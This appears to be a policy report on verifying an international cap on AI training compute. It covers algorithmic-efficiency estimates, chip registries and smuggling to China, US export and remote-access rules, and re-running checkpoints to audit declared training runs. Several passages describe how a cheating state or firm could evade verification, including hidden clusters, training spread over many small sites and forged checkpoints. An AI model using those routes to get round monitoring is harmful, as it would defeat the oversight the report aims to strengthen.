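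The best-known estimate is that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance falls by a factor of three each year. It comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which fitted a scaling law to models released between 2012 and 2023. A scaling law predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of training data, and the paper's version lets both become exponentially more effective over time. The data cover only pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text.

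Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated a sixfold fall. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into a single scale of capability. Three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained by one recipe at several sizes, then showed how much capability extra compute buys by itself. If k is the gain for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute, and Δb is the yearly gain at the frontier that compute does not explain, the yearly improvement in efficiency is

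e^(Δb/k) = e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

The result depends heavily on k. Across the three families, the estimates run from no improvement at all to a fiftyfold one.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) used the length of tasks that models can complete instead of test scores, and estimated about 3.5 times a year. This measure includes improvements made after pre-training, but the estimate of compute's contribution comes from only two model families.

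The highest figures are in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each of several capability levels, it draws a line through the models that set successive records for reaching that level with the least compute. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line, and about 60-fold on an average weighted by the author's judgment. The author expects about 20-fold, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that such lines often pass through only a handful of models, and that one of them implies an absurd 30,000-fold fall. But the method does measure how much compute it takes to match an existing model, which is what a cheater would care about.

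Epoch AI's own best guess is tenfold, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. Suppose that a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train on the day a treaty is signed. Two years later, the estimates imply the following:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Estimate from | FLOP needed after two years | H100s needed for a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | For comparison | 10²⁶ | 32,000 |
| 3-fold | *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,600 |
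| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 890 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI | 10²⁴ | 320 |
| 16-fold | MIRI, median | 3.9 × 10²³ | 130 |
| 60-fold | MIRI, weighted average | 2.8 × 10²² | 9 |

Even the lowest estimate would make a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP about nine times too loose within two years. At first, a verifier who had missed 10,000 chips would have more than nine months to find them before they finished the original run. Two years later, the verifier would have about a month.

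A compute cap would probably slow algorithmic progress without stopping it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) attributes 88 per cent of the efficiency gains it measured to two changes that help more as training runs grow. These were the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and data. If most gains depend on scale, stopping runs from growing would hold back much of the improvement. But the evidence comes from very small experiments, of 10¹⁸ FLOP or less, extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI also thinks that much recent progress came from better data, which the experiments did not test.

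### Why a lasting halt would also limit research

If the gains continued at threefold a year, a 90-day run that takes 32,000 H100s at signing would fit on a single H100 after nine and a half years, or after four and a half at tenfold a year. The verifier would have to watch ever smaller clusters and eventually, as MIRI's draft warns, ordinary people's computers. Progress can also come suddenly. The draft cites an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years' progress at the usual rate.

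Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, concludes that a durable halt must cover algorithms and data as well as compute, because progress in one makes up for limits on another. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, thinks any restraint lasting more than a few months would need some limits on research. Both work at MIRI, which wants a long halt. A government seeking only a short pause, or willing to lower its cap every year, would have less need to control research.

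Verifying a ban on research would be harder than counting chips. Scher cites a study by Barnett, which found that about half the innovations behind the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 were developed with less computing capacity than eight H100s provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

Several things make the verifier's job easier. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips, which are easier to notice. Perhaps only tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the most capable models. Scher also expects criminal penalties to cut the effort spent on such research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level, but calls this estimate speculative. If effort fell to 10 per cent and progress slowed in proportion, a threefold gain in efficiency would take ten years instead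 of one. A secret state project might progress much faster, since it could hire the best people and protect them from prosecution.

Scher lists 28 ways to check or support research limits. For hidden projects, the most promising are whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work. An agreement could pay informants and offer their families asylum. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects. At declared laboratories, AI programs could read the code and report only possible violations, so human inspectors would see few trade secrets. Inspectors could also check whether training runs on monitored chips used unfamiliar methods. A secret team might then invent a better algorithm but be unable to use it on the large clusters where it would matter most.

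None of these measures would work well against a secret data centre, which Scher considers the hardest problem. The problem would become harder if AI systems learned to do most AI research, because a hidden project would then need chips but few scientists who might reveal it. Scher is uncertain how easily countries could verify a research ban, and warns that governments could misuse the same tools for surveillance and political repression.

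### Compute spent after the initial training

After pre-training, developers improve a model through further training, known as post-training, for example by rewarding correct solutions to problems. A cap on pre-training alone would not cover this. Epoch AI lists an estimate that early "reasoning" models, trained in this way to work through a problem before answering, gained as much on some tests as they would have from a tenfold increase in training compute. Developers publish little about how much compute post-training takes, so its rate of progress is even less certain than that of pre-training.

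MIRI's draft lets an owner keep up to sixteen H100s undeclared. Those chips would reach the draft's limit on further training of an existing model in about six months, if the model fitted in their memory. The chip limit is therefore a much better barrier to training a new model from scratch than to improving an existing one.

A cheater can also use a large model to teach a smaller one, a technique called distillation. In an early case described by Epoch AI, DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of its teacher's abilities for about 3 per cent of the compute. A treaty that counted only the compute used to train the smaller model would miss most of the compute behind it.

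Models can also use more compute while answering. Barnett says that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips may run on a few. If using more compute to answer made a permitted model dangerous, inspectors would have to examine the everyday services that most proposals leave alone. The problem would be smaller if dangerous results took so much compute that only large, already monitored clusters could produce them.

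### Training spread over many sites

A cap that exempts small clusters relies on large training runs needing a large data centre. Developers usually prefer one because chips in training must constantly exchange results and long-distance connections are slow, but a cheater might accept the delay. Scher and Thiergart think several sites of about 5,000 chips could share a large run. Seven such sites could do 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days if they lost no efficiency by working together. Under MIRI's sixteen-chip exemption, about twenty undeclared clusters working together could reach the forbidden 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days.

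Real networks would slow both runs, but how much depends on techniques that are still improving. MIRI's draft would restrict research on those techniques. Barnett suggests other responses, including limiting the total memory of an unmonitored cluster, reducing the maximum size of such a cluster, and asking internet providers to look for the traffic that distributed training produces. A skilled cheater might disguise the traffic, and reducing the maximum size would subject more people to inspection.

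To judge a breach's significance, the verifier should therefore add up all the chips it might have missed, wherever they are. Fifty overlooked sites with 200 chips each could together be as serious as one with 10,000. Baker and colleagues say a verifier must rule out such scattered collections, though they focus on uses involving thousands of chips for several months. Their methods would suit a cap near 10²⁶ FLOP better than one at 10²⁴.

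### How much time the verifier has

A cheater's run must take longer than it takes others to detect it and respond. This gives a limit on the number of chips a verifier can afford to miss:

chips = cap ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × time to detect and respond)

If detection and response together take six months, about 16,000 H100s are enough to reach a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP in that time. A cap of 10²⁵ would take 1,600, and a cap of 10²⁴ would take 160. If the delay were one month, which is the IAEA's detection goal for fresh plutonium, reaching each cap would take about six times as many chips. Detection and response in arms control have often been much slower. The Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk went unnoticed for about 18 months, and the dispute over Russia's 9M729 missile lasted six years.

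A late response may also achieve less against a forbidden model than against a missile, which inspectors can watch being destroyed. Barnett notes that the weights of the leading open models (the numbers that make up a trained model) take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. A government could delete a forbidden model and still be unable to prove that no copy remained. Other states must therefore stop the training run before it finishes if the model itself is the danger, but if the danger is only that a rival gets ahead, they can respond later by resuming their own development.

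Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a race to get ahead. Two countries pause AI development, with one of them six months behind. The follower may then secretly resume, both doing its own research and copying what the leader has already achieved. In the simplest version, the time it needs to catch up is

T = (1/δ) ln(1 + δG/a)

where G is the gap in capability, a is the speed of the follower's own research and δ is the share of the gap it closes each month by copying. Copying becomes less useful as the gap narrows, so the follower needs 12 months to make up a six-month lag. But Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause, which makes the follower's own research faster. After one year of the pause it could catch up in 8.6 months, and after two years in 5.7. A system that took ten months to find a violation would be quick enough at the start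 and too slow a year later.

Gan then asks how likely detection must be to deter cheating. In the example, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, a successful secret advance 3.2, and an open race 1.0. A cheater who is caught in time ends up in the race. If p is the chance of being caught, cheating does not pay when

p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5

which requires p to be at least 32 per cent. As the time available shrinks, reaching 32 per cent takes more intensive monitoring, until it costs more than the countries gain from cooperating. This happens after about 19 months in the example, or 32 months if monitoring costs half as much.

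A verifier who wants only to deter a rational rival might accept those odds, but a rival that tried a secret advance would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. A verifier who doubts that the rival can be deterred would want better odds. Keeping the rival's chance of success below 10 per cent would take six times as much monitoring, more than either country in Gan's example would pay for even on the first day.

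Gan presents these figures as an illustration and has no evidence for the values placed on winning or surviving. The model also leaves out false alarms. Its window shrinks as computing power grows, so freezing the number and quality of chips would stop the shrinking in the model, though better algorithms could still shorten the window in practice. In one simulation, the follower overtakes the paused leader but still loses the race, because the leader restarts after three years and reaches the most advanced level first. In that case, the follower's breach would be significant only if it could exploit its temporary lead before then.

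## Whether undeclared chips can be found

A verifier that wants to rule out a secret training run has to know where nearly all of the world's AI chips are, including those nobody has declared. Chips made after an agreement begins are easier to track, because the verifier can follow each one from the factory to a monitored data centre, but it has to search for older chips wherever their owners now keep them. Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit concerned with threats to human survival, think governments could already track new chips. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, as dangerous training runs come to need fewer chips.

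An earlier survey, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024), covers methods that need different amounts of cooperation. A state can use satellites, financial intelligence and import data without anyone's consent, but these work poorly against a determined effort to hide chips. On-site inspections give more assurance, but the other government must agree to them. Checks built into the chips could give still more, though older chips lack them.

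### From the factory to the data centre

After printing the processors on silicon wafers, the chipmaker TSMC joins each one to several stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Koopmanschap and Barten see no alternative supplier of comparable scale for this step, called advanced packaging. Other companies make the memory, so an inspector can compare their records with TSMC's. An H100 has five working memory stacks, so 500,000 stacks are enough for at most 100,000 chips. If the memory makers had shipped that many stacks for H100s and TSMC reported only 90,000 finished chips, the inspector would ask what had happened to the other 50,000 stacks.

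Some of the difference would be faulty chips that the factory scrapped. But in a batch of a million chips, an error of one percentage point in the estimated scrap rate would leave 10,000 chips unexplained.

The manufacturer could give each finished chip a unique identifier, and a registry could record its owner and location. A secret key stored inside the chip would let a verifier confirm its identity electronically, which is more reliable than reading a serial number off a label. Owners would have to report every sale or move. Under Koopmanschap and Barten's scheme, the authorities would normally refuse to let a chip go to a place the agreement doesn't cover. A few chips might still go missing in transit, which matters more when a few are enough for a violation. But the method doesn't stop working at any particular size, because it tracks each chip separately.

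A registry is only useful if it names the real buyer. In 2024 TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, after a processor it had made for Sophgo turned up in a Huawei product, which US sanctions were meant to prevent. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei. TSMC knew how many chips it had made but not where they would end up.

If chip tracking broke down altogether, governments could stop production until they had repaired the tracking system. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is feasible because few factories would have to close. They assess only technical feasibility, and closing those factories would be extremely expensive.

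### Checking location by signal

Once a chip is in use, a verifier can check roughly where it is by timing a message. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its secret key and returns it, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometres away.

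That is precise enough to tell some countries apart. The Malaysian state of Johor, a data centre hub, is roughly 2,000 kilometres from Hainan, the nearest Chinese province. A chip in Hainan would need at least 13 milliseconds to answer a server in Johor. A slow network can make a chip seem farther away than it is, which may cause a false alarm, but nothing can make it seem closer as long as its key stays secret.

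The method can't locate a chip that doesn't respond. If 1 per cent of a million registered chips were switched off or disconnected on a given day for ordinary reasons, the verifier would have 10,000 unresponsive chips and couldn't tell from the signals whether any had been diverted. Someone would have to check in person or ask the owner for an explanation.

Signals are probably still the best value. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), relaying reporting by MIT Technology Review, compares them with inspections and companies' sworn statements. MIT Technology Review considered signals the hardest of the three to evade. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group in Washington, found in September 2026 that they were also the cheapest.

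### What satellites and power records reveal

Chips outside the registry won't respond to any server, so a verifier has to look for the buildings that house them. A data centre turns almost all the electricity it uses into heat, and the cooling equipment is often visible from above. How unusual it looks depends on the site's size. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's descriptions with the time the chips would need to reach two possible caps, using the same assumptions as before.

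| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, rare on so small a building | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those at hospitals and supermarkets | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a site the size of a 12-metre container | 9.5 months | About 80 years |

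A site with 10,000 chips needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above roughly 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3 per cent of smaller ones do, so a row of towers beside a small building attracts attention. Joshua Clymer's program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four of the smaller sites that Koopmanschap and Barten report on.

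The evidence for a limit near 10,000 chips is thin because it comes mainly from that one program. An intelligence agency with better images and more analysts might find smaller sites. The figure also applies only if nobody is trying to hide the building. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten do not think a verifier could completely rule out a site of 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, although they think the larger one would be difficult to hide.

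Electricity records have a similar limit. Data centres draw a high, steady load day and night, while most commercial buildings use less power after closing time. But cryptocurrency mines and some factories also run continuously. American officials have identified 137 large cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW. A verifier would need the utilities' cooperation to get the records, and would then have to investigate many such sites to find one hidden data centre. Millions of ordinary business customers each draw about as much power as a 0.1 MW data centre.

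How small a site a verifier must be able to find depends on the cap on training compute. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight sets of proposals, four of which include a maximum for a single training run. MIRI's draft treaty has the lowest, at 10²⁴ FLOP, and two others would allow up to 10²⁷. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s would take about eight years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, so a verifier who could find only larger sites would have time to look for it by other means. Under MIRI's limit, a site with 1,000 chips would need only a month to break the rule, and satellites could miss it. Informants and defectors would then be more useful than images, but a small site employs few people who could come forward.

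### Older chips and home-made chips

A country would declare most of its existing chips for the registry when it joined the agreement, and the verifier would have to find any that its government or companies left out. Public research by Epoch AI has traced most of the world's frontier AI chips to an owning company, which gives the verifier a starting point. Epoch attributes 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could reduce the number with no known owner to roughly a million.

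A million chips is 20 times the 50,000 that, if left undeclared, would be enough for a 10²⁶ FLOP run within two months. Most of the million probably belong to ordinary companies too small for Epoch AI to have noticed, so the figure is an upper limit on how many chips could be hidden rather than an estimate of how many are hidden. Locations are harder to find than owners. Epoch AI has traced only about 15 per cent of the world's frontier chips to specific buildings, though it limited its search to large sites that it could confirm from public sources.

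If no new chips escaped tracking, the untracked stock would gradually wear out or become obsolete, which would help the verifier. But better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a dangerous model. If that amount fell by a factor of three each year, a hidden stock would have to shrink by a factor of 27 over three years to be no more dangerous than before.

Chips a country makes itself are a separate problem. When a country imports chips, foreign manufacturers and shippers have records that the verifier can compare with the country's declarations. But China also makes AI chips, most of them designed by Huawei and manufactured by the Chinese firm SMIC. If a Chinese company also made the memory, every record of those chips could be in China.

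Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could secretly build a factory for frontier chips today, because such factories are too large and complex. They would have production halted at any factory that inspectors could not track. But a known factory could still report fewer chips than it made, and catching this would require inspectors or reliable instruments inside the plant. Koopmanschap and Barten do not examine how China and the United States would check each other's domestic enforcement, which may be the hardest part of tracking new chips.

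Chinese inspectors in the United States would face the same difficulty. The newsletter ChinaTalk expected American data centres to have 56 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2026. A 10 MW site is less than one five-thousandth of that. Even if the American government was honest, China would have to look for a small unlawful cluster among a very large number of lawful ones.

### Smuggling to China

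US export controls are the closest thing to a real test of chip tracking. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have moved an unknown number there. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips had reached China illegally in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. That estimate, now nearly two years old, relies on indirect evidence such as reported cases, and the top of its range is more than 20 times the bottom.

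Nvidia, which designs most of the restricted chips, disagrees. According to Infobae, the company said in October 2026 that the diversion authorities and journalists had found was "insignificant" and tiny compared with the computing power China already had. Nvidia has an interest in a low figure because it sells the chips and would have to build any tracking into them. Discovered cases are also a poor guide to the total because, like lists of known treaty violations, they leave out whatever went undetected.

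The case of Megaspeed, a data centre firm in Singapore, shows how large the uncertainty is. The firm has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips, and ChinaTalk notes that the US government has confirmed a criminal investigation. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, that sum would buy about 240,000 H100s. Megaspeed says it complies with export law, and no public evidence establishes how many of its chips, if any, went to China. If most did, this one customer could account for more chips than the think tank's median estimate for all smuggling in 2024.

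Models can also give clues about the chips used to train them. ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which found signs that four Chinese developers had trained six leading models on Blackwell chips, an Nvidia generation newer than the H100. Chinese companies can get these chips only by renting or smuggling them. If DePue is right, either someone violated the export controls or the controls left a lawful way to use the chips, but it's impossible to tell which from the models.

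### Tracking laws and Nvidia's software

The Chip Security Act would require tracking of advanced American chips sent abroad. When its sponsors introduced the bill in May 2025, they said the technology already existed. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed the conversation.

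Nvidia's software gives Foster's account some support. In December 2025 the company introduced Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres, and confirmed to Reuters that the software could identify the country a chip was in. A year later, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that Nvidia would require customers outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips ("neoclouds") to use the software so that the US government could audit the chips' locations.

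This would cover an important group of customers, but the software can't report on chips it isn't running on. A reseller who sends chips to a forbidden buyer has no reason to install it. An auditor would have to compare the chips that report in with Nvidia's sales records and look for the missing ones.

Congress had not passed the Chip Security Act by early December 2026, but its leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. The Megaspeed case had added to the pressure to pass the act. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over reports that a former Megaspeed executive with close ties to him was a Chinese intelligence asset. The board reinstated Huang 11 days later, after President Trump lobbied it.

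The bill leaves much to the Commerce Department. Under the version that a House committee passed in March, the department would have up to a year to require a tracking mechanism, which could be periodic audits instead of signals from the chip. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, objects that the bill does not require audits to be random or at short notice, as nuclear inspections often are. An operator who knows when the auditors will arrive can prepare for them. The department could add such a requirement when it writes the detailed rules.

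Even good tracking would only locate a diverted chip, because the bill would not let anyone switch it off. Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require each advanced chip to confirm it had a valid licence before going online.

### The rule on rented computing

A chip can be at its registered location and still serve someone the exporter was not allowed to supply. Chinese companies have rented computing power from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere, so the chips never had to enter China. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed this in a rule that it released on 16 November 2026 and that took effect three days later.

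BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if the supplier knows the data centre will give "a significant volume of computing power" to certain companies. These are companies headquartered, or with a parent company headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after buying the chips. Data centres that already had such customers had 90 days to get a licence or face future export restrictions.

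The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. For an H100 working with 16-bit numbers, that is

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. The Vanguard USA (2026) gives TechCrunch's rounder figure of about 750. Running for a year, that many chips could do roughly 10²⁵ FLOP of training. BIS counts data centres that share work over a network as one, which prevents a company from treating parts of the same cluster separately.

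Satellites can't show who is renting a chip, so the rule relies on suppliers and data centres to know their customers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters must keep records of the data centre's checks on who owns and controls its clients. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the exporter must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping. This puts the burden of resolving doubts on the exporter, much as MIRI's draft treaty puts it on the owner of chips that inspectors can't check.

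The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose which videos or products people see. Applying it therefore requires knowing what the chips are doing as well as who rents them. ChinaTalk points out that DayOne, which runs the two largest sites with suspected Chinese tenants in Johor, gets 69 per cent of its revenue from a company that is probably ByteDance, TikTok's owner. A loose reading of the exemption could leave a large share of the rented chips outside the rule.

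BIS also began requiring licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher risk of diversion. Chips for American-owned companies are exempt if the exporter reports them. Malaysia's trade minister said separately that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. If American officials could compare those disclosures with export records, they would have something close to the two-sided accounting a treaty would need.

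### How much computing power China has

In April 2026 ChinaTalk estimated that remote access supplied more than a third of China's computing power. By November, using a new model, it put the share at roughly a fifth. Over much of the same period, ChinaTalk's count from Epoch AI's data showed an increase of about 700,000 H100-equivalents at sites in Johor and on the Indonesian island of Batam whose tenants are probably Chinese. China's other computing power may have grown even faster, but such a large fall within seven months probably reflects the new model more than a real change in the share.

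The estimate also depends on which chips it includes. Rented chips are usually in larger clusters than Chinese-made ones, so ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips make up about a third of the computing power China can use to train its most advanced models. It puts the rented amount at around 1.2 million H100-equivalents and calls its numbers illustrative.

If the 1.2 million rented H100-equivalents are a fifth of the total, China has access to about 6 million, of which 4.8 million are not rented. Epoch AI attributed only 1.12 million chips to China. This gap suggests that outsiders could be wrong about China's stock by far more than the tens of thousands of chips that would matter under a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP. It doesn't prove that either count is wrong, because the two may cover different dates and different kinds of chip.

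The same uncertainty makes it hard to predict what the new rule will achieve. In ChinaTalk's model, every 10 percentage points of rented computing power that the rule stops would delay China's progress in frontier computing by a little over a month by the end of 2028. How much the rule stops will depend on which licences BIS approves and how many customers hide who they are.

### Whether a treaty would do better

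Supporters of a compute cap can argue that the smuggling record makes tracking look worse than it would be under a treaty. Export controls operate without the target country's help. China has no duty to look for smuggled chips or tell Washington about them, American inspectors can't visit Chinese data centres, and until recently Nvidia's chips did not have to report their location. A treaty could provide for declarations, a shared registry, inspections and access to electricity records. The Chinese government would also have agreed to stop its companies from buying untracked chips.

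A counterargument is that a state could hide chips better than smugglers can. Smugglers have to make a profit, use banks and deal with customers who may talk, and journalists have uncovered several of their networks. A government would control the customs service, the electricity company and building permits, and it could put the chips on a military base and keep foreign aircraft away. The Soviet Union hid the scale of its biological weapons programme, which needed far more people than a data centre does.

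Both arguments are sound, but they apply mainly to different chips. A treaty would track new chips from foreign factories much better than export controls do, since manufacturers, shippers and buyers would all have to report the same transactions. It would help less with chips a government had already put aside, or with chips from its own factories that never entered the records. The verifier would still depend on satellites, informants and intelligence work to find those.

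The opening declaration would therefore be the most dangerous point in the agreement. Dewey had the same worry about Soviet SS-20 launchers in 1987. Koopmanschap and Barten think a verifier could not completely rule out an undeclared site of up to 100,000 H100s. A government that left that many chips off its declaration could finish a 10²⁶ FLOP run in about a month. Governments could reduce the risk by starting the registry and exchanging sales records years before any cap took effect, while owners still had little reason to hide their chips.

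## Whether the use of known chips can be checked

Even a complete register of the world's AI chips would not show what any of them was computing. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, an inspector standing next to a computer can learn essentially nothing about what it is computing without special tools. The company running the computer could let the inspector read its code and examine its models, but those are the secrets it most wants to protect.

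Cryptographers and computer scientists have spent decades on this problem. Lawfare describes an arrangement in which a company runs an agreed program on its own secret data and gives a rival only the result, in a form that lets the rival confirm that the right program ran on the right data. The program might add up the FLOP used to train a model and report only whether the total was under the cap. The hard part is making sure that the company entered the real data, left nothing out and used a computer nobody had tampered with.

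### Four claims and six kinds of evidence

Baker and colleagues, whose work was led from the research organisation RAND, break the task into four claims. If all four are true, the party is complying:

1. The chips really did the work that their owner declared.
2. The declared work obeys the rules.
3. The known data centres did no large amount of undeclared work.
4. Nobody has a large hidden group of chips.

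A cheater needs to get away with only one false claim, and would choose the one the verifier checks worst. If checks caught 95 per cent of breaches at known data centres but only 30 per cent of hidden data centres, a sensible cheater would build a hidden one, and better monitoring of known chips would add little. A cheater could also split a violation between known and hidden chips. Baker and colleagues suggest countering this by setting the threshold for each check at, for example, half the amount that would matter.

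They describe six kinds of evidence, which they call layers. Each layer should be able to test all four claims, so that if one layer fails, the others can still test them.

| Layer | What it would do at a known data centre | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Each chip signs a record of the code, data and model it used | The verifier has to trust the chip |
| Network taps | Devices copy a sample of the data passing between chips, for comparison with the declared work | The best places for a tap are inside hardware that manufacturers would have to redesign |
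| Analogue sensors | Meters record power use, heat or electromagnetic signals, while separate chips re-run samples of the declared work | The readings give only a rough measure of computation |
| Whistleblowers | Employees report violations in confidence | Success depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question employees and compare their answers | Employees may lie convincingly |
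| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries cannot easily confirm the findings |

The layers are probably less independent than they appear in the table. Taps and sensors both need a secure place to analyse their data, and someone who compromised that place might defeat both. A small, loyal team could defeat both whistleblower programmes and interviews.

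### Re-running part of a training run

Suppose an agreement caps training runs at 10²⁶ FLOP, and a company with 40,000 H100s in a declared data centre reports that it spent 90 days training one model with 9.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just under the cap. The verifier could test this report by combining re-runs with sensor readings.

The company first has to commit to a record of its training run. Every hour during training, it saves a copy of the unfinished model, called a checkpoint, together with the code and data that lead from each checkpoint to the next. It sends the verifier a hash of each file, which is a short string of characters calculated from the contents. Nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash, but any change to the file would produce a different hash. The company can therefore keep its files secret but cannot change them later unnoticed, though the hashes do not prove that the records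 were true in the first place.

The verifier then picks some of the hours at random. The company loads the files for those hours into a trusted cluster, a small group of chips that the verifier supplies and operates inside a room that the company guards. The company controls what leaves the room. It can block radio signals with metal shielding and search people for storage devices on their way out. The cluster repeats the training from the first checkpoint of each chosen hour and compares the result with the next checkpoint. The verifier learns only whether they match.

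A match is good evidence that the declared code and data lead from one checkpoint to the next. It does not prove that these 40,000 chips did the work at the stated time, because the company might have done it elsewhere. The company might also have skipped the training and forged checkpoints that pass the test. Baker and colleagues think further tests could expose such forgeries, but they list designing those tests as an unsolved problem. The verifier should also always check the first hour, because if the company secretly started from a model it had already trained, every later hour could match and the total would still be too low.

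A mismatch does not prove cheating either, because computers round numbers. If a computer keeps only three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, but adding the two 0.4s together first gives 101. Thousands of chips can therefore get slightly different results when they add the same numbers in a different order. The verifier can ignore small differences, which leaves some room to cheat, or require the company to record enough detail to repeat the calculation in the same order.

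The size of the trusted cluster limits how much the verifier can check. With 400 H100s, one hundredth of the company's number, the verifier would need about 100 hours to repeat one hour of training. In 90 days it could check 21 of the 2,160 hours of training. If 10 per cent of the hours were false, it would have an 89 per cent chance of checking at least one of them. If only 1 per cent were false, the chance would be 19 per cent. Saving a checkpoint every six minutes instead of every hour would raise that chance to 89 per cent, because the same cluster could check ten times as many pieces. But the company would have to store ten times as many checkpoints, and each can take up terabytes.

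Once the verifier trusts the records, checking them against a compute cap is mostly arithmetic, because the model's design and the amount of training data determine how many operations the training took. A rule about what the model can do would be harder to check, because the cluster would have to run tests on the model.

### Looking for missing computation

Re-running can confirm only what the company declared. To find work that the company left out, the verifier has to estimate how much the chips did in total. Baker and colleagues describe three warning signs: the declared work took longer than it should have, the chips used more power than that work needed, or the chips' detailed physical readings do not match the declared work.

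The company in the example would have to explain the first of these. To do 9.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, its chips must have run at 30 per cent of their peak speed. If its software could reach 40 per cent, the training needed only 67.5 days, and the remaining 22.5 days were enough for another 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the company used that time to keep training the same model, the total would be about 1.24 × 10²⁶ FLOP, well over the cap. But it might truthfully reply that its software was inefficient or that chips kept breaking down. To judge the reply, the verifier needs a reliable estimate of how fast the work could have gone, and how to produce one is also on the list of unsolved problems.

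Power readings would help, but chips also use electricity to move data, so power gives only a rough estimate of FLOP. If the verifier's estimate could be wrong by 5 per cent, the company could hide about 4.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is a small breach of a 10²⁶ cap, but it would be enough for four runs above MIRI's proposed limit of 10²⁴. Baker and colleagues think external devices suit agreements that can tolerate a small share of undeclared computing, probably in their early years, before better algorithms make that share more dangerous.

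The most accurate version might need a sensor for every chip, which means millions of devices. One sensor per rack of servers would be cheaper but less precise.

Network taps could provide more direct evidence, since chips constantly exchange results during training. A tap that recorded all these exchanges might show whether the chips did anything besides the declared work. However, much of this traffic passes through proprietary parts built into or next to the chips, where taps would be harder to install, and taps farther away would miss some of it. No tap helps if the company encrypts the traffic and doesn't share the key.

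If the numbers are inconsistent, Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier first ask for an explanation. It could then investigate, demand stricter checks at that site, ask the company to pause the chips, or impose a partial penalty.

### Why distrust favours separate devices

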